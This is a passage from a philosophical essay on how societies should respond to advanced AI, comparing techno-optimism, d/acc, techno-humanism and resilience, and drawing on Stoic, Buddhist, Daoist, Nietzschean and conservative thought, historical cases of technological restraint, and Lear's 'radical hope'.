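The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks the harm caused by delay should decide the matter. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He wants to abandon the precautionary principle, the idea that people should restrict a technology that might do serious harm even before they have proof. He believes this principle would have prevented almost all progress since the discovery of fire.

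Excessive caution does real harm. Ngo, who criticises the manifesto, gives the example of a malaria vaccine that spent 23 years in clinical trials, six of them because the World Health Organization wanted extra precautions after other regulators had approved it. But Fortune (2023) points out that AI could also end lives, and doubts that anyone seriously wants to slow its use in science and medicine. In the calculation above, Andreessen counts the harm from waiting but leaves out p. If delaying a cure is murder, releasing a technology that kills people is surely at least as bad.

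Andreessen accepts that machines take decisions away from people, but thinks that material abundance gives them more freedom than they lose. That may be true of someone who can afford to live where she likes, but it is less convincing for decisions people have to make together, such as who should own the machines. He also rejects a universal basic income because "man was meant to be useful". If AI made human effort unnecessary, that ideal would count against the technology he wants to speed up.

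The philosopher Hans Jonas came close to the opposite view in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. According to Philopedia's entry on the book, Jonas wanted people to give worst cases more weight than hoped-for benefits when a technology might do irreparable harm. He called this a "heuristics of fear". Fear can be useful because people often recognise what matters to them only when they might lose it.

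The rule of giving extra weight to bad outcomes is persuasive when only one choice could end in disaster. However, refusing a technology can also end in disaster. For example, a country that banned advanced AI might later face a pandemic that AI could have stopped. People then need to know which disaster is more likely, and the rule doesn't help them work that out.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to reduce the danger without giving up the benefits. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, quotes his view that "not just magnitude but also direction matters". Buterin calls his policy "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. It means developing defensive technologies faster than offensive ones. He cites Switzerland, which has been easy to trade with and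 hard to invade, as an example of how defence can support free government. If better defences cut the risk in the earlier example from 20% to 5%, they would be worth 1.5, without any delay.

Nielsen admires this vision but doubts that people can easily tell defensive technologies from offensive ones, since many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive. Markets also supply too little safety, because the companies that provide it capture only a small part of its value. Nielsen worries most that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that are easy to make and could destroy civilisation. If no defence against them is possible, people's only protection may be never to discover them.

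Buterin has since considered stronger measures. Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Co-founder Vitalik Buterin Cites Dangers of AI, Shares Solution* reports that in January 2025 he suggested a "soft pause", which could cut the world's available computing power by 99% for a year or two. According to Bitcoinist, he still thinks halting research would do great harm and fail to stop rogue actors. He also distrusts plans that give a small group control of AI. In nine polls of his Twitter followers, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a monopoly by any one group, though Nielsen notes that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are especially likely to distrust central control.

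Defence is also less useful if nobody is attacking, as in gradual disempowerment. Buterin recognises this problem and expects societies that insist on human control to lose out to those that don't. He suggests that people could keep up by connecting their brains to computers. Nielsen replies that even when anyone may change a piece of software, very few people have the skill and time to do it. People who connected their brains to computers might therefore still depend on whoever made the technology.

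Ngo's alternative is "techno-humanism", a term he borrows from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Ngo thinks that techno-optimism was right for almost all of history, but that technology has also increased the scale of war, exploitation and accidents. He compares civilisation to a teenager driving fast, who needs reliable steering and brakes more than extra speed. He wants researchers to study how AI systems acquire their motives, test better ways of voting and making decisions, and work out which human values technology should serve.

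Ngo's approach relies on kinds of progress that have been especially difficult. AI may also speed up engineering more than wisdom, because a programmer can quickly test whether software runs, but nobody has an equally clear test of whether a political decision is wise. If understanding kept falling behind, people following the approach would not know how long to keep slowing down. Ngo himself says techno-humanists still need to describe a future that people would want to work for.

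Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, pay more attention to institutions. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the wish to protect existing arrangements from any change. They accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time", but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. For example, AI might discover drugs quickly while patients still wait years for clinical trials, so Kapoor and his colleagues want to ask how trials could become faster.

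They also want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. This would make a catastrophe less severe rather than less likely. If resilience improved the catastrophe's score from −9 to −3, the expected value at a 20% risk would rise from −1.0 to +0.2. But nobody can recover from extinction, so resilience would have to stop a disaster before it went that far.

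In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would do much more harm than good if AI resembles electricity or the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. It argues that AI may be different enough from earlier technologies to make governance and technical safety research urgent. Resilience would be useful in either case, but a long pause in AI development would be much easier to justify if the reply is right.

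In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, the consultant Neely (2026) considers the objection that organisations which change quickly may remove controls they later miss. Neely answers that doing nothing isn't neutral, because AI tools will arrive anyway. That is true, but the objection is especially serious if people could lose their influence. Many delays occur because a person has to read something and may refuse to approve it. A drug regulator could save a year by dropping a duplicate form and keep human control, but it would give up that control if it saved the year by letting an AI approve drugs for reasons that no official understands.

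### Hoping for a good outcome without expecting one

Andreessen ends the manifesto by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that "we have a duty to be optimistic" because the future is open and people are responsible for it. This is a good reason to work for a better future but not to expect one, just as a doctor can have good reason to do everything possible for a patient she expects to die.

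The value of acting depends on how much difference it makes:

value of acting = (P(good outcome if people act) − P(good outcome if they don't)) × what is at stake

Raising people's chance of keeping their influence from 30% to 40% is worth as much as raising it from 80% to 90%, so a pessimist can have as much reason to act as an optimist. Someone who thinks the chance will stay the same whatever people do has no such reason, whether they put it at 5% or 95%.

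Danaher adds that hope can itself improve the outcome. He cites studies of people with HIV or breast cancer in which those who believed they could influence their health tended to do better, perhaps because they felt less stress and took better care of themselves. But people who were less ill may also have found it easier to be hopeful, and results for individual patients are weak evidence about whole societies. Danaher's argument draws on the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who warns that positive beliefs help only if people make realistic plans and act on them. Expecting everything to be fine can have the opposite effect.

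Hope can change the outcome when people will cooperate only if they expect others to. Ten AI companies, for example, might each be willing to limit their most dangerous research if the other nine do the same. If all ten expect agreement, they sign and the agreement succeeds, but if they all expect failure, nobody signs and it fails. Hope would still be a mistake if one company planned to cheat, so the others would want inspections.

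Hope cannot change facts that don't depend on anyone's attitude. An engineer's hope that an AI system is safe does not make it safer, and may lead her to stop testing it too soon. She might reasonably be hopeful while negotiating a safety agreement and put that hope aside in the laboratory.

Fear can also change what happens. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," Jonas wrote, in a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, and he thought it would be unjust to mock the alarmists later because the doom never came. The introduction to Jonas's *The Heuristics of Fear* says he hoped to become "a Cassandra in reverse". In Greek myth, Cassandra's prophecies were true but nobody believed them, whereas Jonas wanted people to believe his warnings and act so that they did not come true.

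When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, either the warning was wrong or people acted on it in time, so people need to look at what happened after the warning. Scientists warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. By contrast, nobody stopped using computers after a 1964 letter to President Johnson warned that they would put people out of work, and people still found work, so that warning was wrong.

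Frightened people can also do great harm. Buterin argues that the fear of exhausting the Earth's resources, which spread in the 1970s, helped inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India. Jonas suggested that tyranny and a "noble lie" might be necessary to stop an ecological crisis, although this can be read sympathetically as another attempt to shock people into acting while they still had a choice. Deliberate exaggeration is risky because people who discover it may ignore the next warning.

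Fear of a rival can lead people to build the technology they are afraid of. Nielsen says that people who justify work on advanced AI by asking what would happen if China built it first have already given up much of their power to choose.

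## What it means to accept change

An engineer who builds advanced AI because she expects a rival country to build it anyway has accepted its arrival in one sense. She may still lie awake worrying about it and think it will be a disaster. "Acceptance" can mean any of four attitudes to a change:

- belief: thinking that it will happen;
- calm: not being distressed by it;
- approval: judging it good;
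- non-resistance: not trying to prevent it.

People arguing about AI often confuse believing that a change will happen with approving of it or not resisting it. Showing that machines will soon do most work gives people a reason to believe it, but not to approve of it or let it happen without resistance.

### A terminal diagnosis

Suppose a doctor tells a woman that cancer will kill her within months. She may believe the doctor and be terrified. She may later find peace without thinking that her death is good. Even if she comes to see death as a welcome release from pain, she may continue treatment because she wants to be at her daughter's wedding. Another patient might refuse treatment because he is exhausted, and still be furious about dying.

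Medical researchers have also conflated these attitudes. *Acceptance in Patients With Cancer* (Dekker, Welling and Labots, 2025) reviewed 54 studies and found no agreed definition of acceptance. Twenty gave no definition. Others defined it as acknowledging the illness, as a sense of peace or as not trying to change the illness's course.

*Peaceful acceptance and struggle with terminal cancer* (De Vincenzo, Quinto and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which patients who knew their prognosis but were not at peace had more anxiety and depression than those who were both aware and at peace. Patients who were at peace without fully knowing their prognosis did about as well as those who were both. Being at peace therefore seems to affect how patients feel more than knowing their prognosis does, though patients who feel better for other reasons may also find it easier to be at peace.

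Understanding their prognosis may matter more for what patients choose. In *Prognostic Awareness and Discussions of Incurability*, a study of people with lung cancer, researchers asked whether patients would want life-extending treatment even if it meant more pain. About 28% of those who understood their prognosis still said yes, compared with about 39% of those who didn't. The gap was clear only after the researchers adjusted for other differences between patients.

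### What four traditions recommend

Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoic philosophy in the Roman Empire, started by distinguishing what is up to us from what is not. *The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus* lists opinions, desires and actions as up to us, and our bodies, property and reputations as not up to us. He thought people are disturbed by their judgements about events, not by the events themselves, and should therefore wish for things to happen as they do.

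This is mainly advice to be calm, but it also involves a kind of approval, because the Stoics believed that a divine order governs the world. A reader who doesn't believe in such an order can still take the advice to be calm but has less reason to approve. Epictetus also accepted resistance. In *The Works of Epictetus*, he praises the senator Helvidius Priscus, who insisted on speaking his mind in the Senate although the emperor Vespasian threatened to kill him.

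Buddhist teaching also recommends belief and calm, but it gives no reason to approve of loss. Access to Insight's *Beyond Coping* includes the Buddha's first sermon, after which a listener understands that whatever arises will also cease. Ageing, illness and death are forms of suffering, and the aim is release from them. Thanissaro Bhikkhu's introduction to the same collection compares the Buddha to a doctor who studies a disease in order to cure it. People still have reason to act even though nothing lasts. According to a verse in *A Taste of Salt*, they should do today's duties today, because death may come tomorrow.

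In another Buddhist text, the Buddha asks a king what he would do if mountains as high as the sky were rolling in from every side, crushing every living thing. The king answers that armies and wealth would be useless, and that he could only live rightly. The mountains stand for ageing and death, which no army could ever stop, so the advice is no guide for a ruler facing a danger that people are creating themselves.

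*The Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic named after the philosopher Zhuang Zhou, goes furthest towards non-resistance. In its most famous passage, Zhuang Zhou wakes from a dream of being a butterfly, unsure whether he is now a butterfly dreaming of being Zhuang Zhou. In a chapter of *The Complete Works Of Chuang Tzu* (an older spelling of the same name), illness bends a man's body out of shape, and he is only curious. He says that if his left arm turns into a rooster, he will use it to keep watch at night. When another man is dying, a friend tells the weeping family not to disturb the process of change. The dying man says that anyone who thinks well of life should think well of death too. The passage recommends all four attitudes, although its approval of change comes from ranking no form above another.

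In the same book, a carpenter passes a gigantic oak that has lived so long only because its wood is useless. In a later chapter, Zhuangzi sees another tree survive for the same reason, then stays with a friend who has a goose killed for dinner because it can't cackle. When his students ask which example to follow, Zhuangzi laughs and says he would try to be somewhere between useful and useless. The tree and the goose were both useless, and whether they lived depended on what somebody else wanted.

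Friedrich Nietzsche asked for more approval of what happens than any of the others. His phrase *amor fati*, or love of fate, means wanting nothing to be different, and loving what is necessary instead of just bearing it. *Nietzsche and Amor Fati* argues that this covers everything that happens, which brings it close to the Stoic idea of fate. But if everything is necessary, then so are any protest against AI and whatever it achieves, so people can't use love of fate to decide in advance whether to give way. Love of fate is also an attitude to one's own life. An employer may be admirable for loving his own misfortune, but not for telling the workers he is dismissing to love theirs.

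### Not up to me, but perhaps up to us

Epictetus distinguished what is up to us from what isn't, and he did so from the standpoint of one person. On his division, what AI will do to society is not up to any of us, because no single person controls it. But people together control many outcomes that none of them controls alone, so it doesn't follow that they should simply accept whatever AI does to society.

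In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to open a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf on the Danube. The opponents won by fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million, and the plant never opened. The result was not up to any single voter, since it would have been the same if she had stayed at home, but it was up to the voters as a group. People may therefore be able to stop a technological change together even when no one person can.

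However, the Austrians had a ballot. Without one, millions who each wanted the plant closed might have had no way to act together. Whether AI is up to us depends on having a similar way to act together, such as a law that binds every company or, since voters in one country can't bind companies in another, a treaty that countries can check.

A Stoic can take part in such an effort, because her own vote or speech is up to her. When Epictetus imagines someone asking what good Priscus did, being only one man, he answers that Priscus was like the purple border on a garment, beautiful in himself and an example to the rest. This is a reasonable answer, because an example can spread. But Epictetus is judging Priscus by his character, not by whether the emperor changed course. A group that wants to change an outcome has to ask which of its tactics work, and campaigners who thought only about acting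 nobly might never do so.

Some people go further and say that if a future is coming, it will come whatever anyone does. Cicero, in *On Fate*, describes an ancient version known as the idle argument:

1. Either it is fated that you will recover from this illness, or it is fated that you will not.
2. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. If it is fated that you will not, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
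4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus rejected the idea that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. Even if everything is fated, you may be fated to recover because you call one. He pointed out that nobody would say a wrestler is fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Similarly, even if the future is fixed and people keep their influence, they could keep it by passing laws in time.

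Chrysippus also thought that people should wait before accepting a misfortune. *Of indifference*, a chapter of Epictetus's *Discourses*, quotes him as choosing whatever suits human nature, such as health, for as long as the future is uncertain. He would move towards illness willingly only if he knew that he was fated to be ill. Researchers disagree by decades about when machines could do all human work, and even more about what would follow. By Chrysippus's rule, it is much too early to welcome the loss of human influence as fate.

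### Have societies ever refused a technology?

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that societies have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of promising technologies that many people at the time thought inevitable. This matters because if technological change were inevitable, this advice would be irrelevant. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases, though many still need investigation and some may not be cases of restraint at all. Electric cars, for example, lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century at least partly because their batteries were poor.

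AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists technologies that people had a large incentive to pursue but didn't. One is geoengineering, which includes spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The list puts its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, yet no country has used it on a large scale. Holding back is harder with AI, though, because a company that builds a better AI can sell it, while a country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone and take most of the blame if something went wrong.

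Military rivalry is a harder test. Most countries have renounced biological weapons under a treaty that opened for signature in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The treaty, which had no inspections, is evidence that governments can agree to give up a weapon, but also that at least one will cheat if nobody checks.

Restraint can also be a mistake. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have tested covid vaccines sooner, but the first one for covid began only in 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. Austria's neighbours went on building reactors after its 1978 vote on nuclear power, so the vote settled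 the matter in Austria but had little effect elsewhere.

These cases show that people don't always build whatever is profitable or powerful, but not that people could restrain AI, which promises unusually large gains to many competing companies and governments. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop it spreading. Inventing something takes capital, skilled people and the prospect of profit, while copying it takes much less. If that is right, restraint is most likely to work on systems that nobody has built yet and very unlikely to work on those that anyone can already download.

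### Improvements worth refusing

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought there was sometimes a reason to stop a change that makes things better. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen was a Marxist and had no wish to preserve injustice, which isn't valuable in the first place.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* gives three reasons for this bias. First, a thing can matter to someone because of their history together, as a worn-out teddy bear does. Second, it can matter as the particular thing it is, so someone who loves an old church would not be satisfied if a slightly finer one replaced it. Third, people should accept some things as they are rather than treat the whole world as material to improve.

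Cohen's bias gives people a reason to refuse some changes even if they would increase total value. A town might keep a choir that sings worse than a machine, or a court might keep human juries, because the choir and the juries are valuable and already exist. But the bias applies only to replacement, so it gives no reason to object to AI-made music if the choir goes on singing.

Cohen's bias is not absolute, and *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes him declining to say how much weight it should have against other considerations. Suppose people should keep an existing thing unless its replacement is at least twice as valuable. That rule would protect the choir from a machine that sings 50% better, but not from one that sings three times as well, if such a comparison makes sense. Successionists imagine vast numbers of happy AIs, and with enough of them, the replacement's value would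 exceed any fixed multiple of humanity's.

Cohen's view may not require a bias. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who wants to produce as much value as possible can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. An original manuscript is then worth more than a perfect copy, so keeping it is the better choice.

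A more practical problem is that the bias protects whatever happens to exist. Today it favours human judges and teachers. If machines had done those jobs well for a century, it would favour the machines, and people who wanted the jobs back would have to overcome it. Cohen's argument is therefore most useful before a change, and it offers no guidance on how to undo one.

### Yielding and steering

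In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers how much of the future people should try to control. He starts from the idea that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is frightening. He finds the comparison useful but says it is far from a conclusive argument.

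A deeper reason for wanting control is what Carlsmith calls "deep atheism", a fundamental mistrust both of nature and of intelligence by itself. Someone with this outlook doesn't expect a mind to be kind just because it is clever, or the future to go well if nobody steers it. Carlsmith has much sympathy with this view, but he warns that it can lead people to want extreme control over the universe, which is what they fear an AI would want.

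Yielding also has obvious dangers. Carlsmith discusses Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and treated them as friends, until a bear killed him and his girlfriend in 2003. Treadwell was sincerely gentle towards the bears, but that did not make the bear gentle towards him. An AI might differ from people at least as much as a bear does, and people would be much less able to defend themselves against it.

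People can steer some changes and leave others alone. A country could ban machines from commanding its army but let its citizens' music, slang and friendships change freely. Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, is a reason to keep control where a mistake would be permanent, but only if those in charge are willing to give up that control later. A government or company that fixed the values of every future AI to match its own would be deciding for people not yet born, who might want something else.

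### Hope after a way of life has ended

The Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains, lived by hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. Late in the nineteenth century, when the herds were almost gone, the United States pressed them to settle on a reservation. Many years later their chief, Plenty Coups, ended his life story at that point, saying that his people's hearts had fallen to the ground and "After this nothing happened."

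The philosopher Jonathan Lear, in *Radical Hope* (2006), takes these words seriously as a description of what the Crow had lost. A Crow warrior could prove his courage by planting a stick in the ground during a battle and refusing to retreat behind it. On the reservation he could still plant a stick, but without battles the act no longer meant anything. Normale News contrasts this loss of meaning with a ban, which people can at least try to defy. *Comments on Jonathan Lear’s Radical Hope* contrasts it with Sparta's defeat of Athens, after which the Athenians temporarily lost their democracy but could still rebuild a working society.

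Plenty Coups answered with what Lear calls radical hope. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2016), Lear defines it as hope for a future good that people do not yet have the concepts to understand. As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed that the buffalo disappeared and a storm flattened every tree except the one where the chickadee lived, a bird that learns by listening to others. The elders took this to mean that the Crow should learn from the white people who were coming. As chief, Plenty Coups urged young people to go to school and travelled to Washington to defend Crow land.

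He had accepted the end of the old life only in the sense that he believed it would come. He was not calm about it and did not think it good. Unlike the Lakota leader Sitting Bull, he did not go to war with the United States, but he kept resisting further losses by other means.

Lear asks what could justify such hope, and what happened to the Crow doesn't settle the question. They survived as a people and still live on part of their homeland, but they lost more than nine-tenths of the land that an 1851 treaty had recognised as theirs. Their alliance with the US Army, which needed Crow scouts against the Lakota, may have helped them keep the rest as much as hope did.

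If AI made human effort unnecessary, the loss would probably be less complete. People would still know what a good nurse was, and could look after their own relatives. But some ideals might lose their meaning, as the warrior's stick did. A father who takes pride in providing for his family could not provide for them, however hard he tried, if nobody needed a provider. Radical hope would mean trusting that his children will find something else to be proud of, although he can't say what.

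Hope of this kind is easy to abuse, because nobody can check a promise of something they can't yet understand. A company could use such a promise to excuse almost any loss. Plenty Coups shared the loss he asked his people to live through, and he had not caused it. Someone who is still deciding whether to impose such a loss on others can't justify it by the hope those people might find afterwards.
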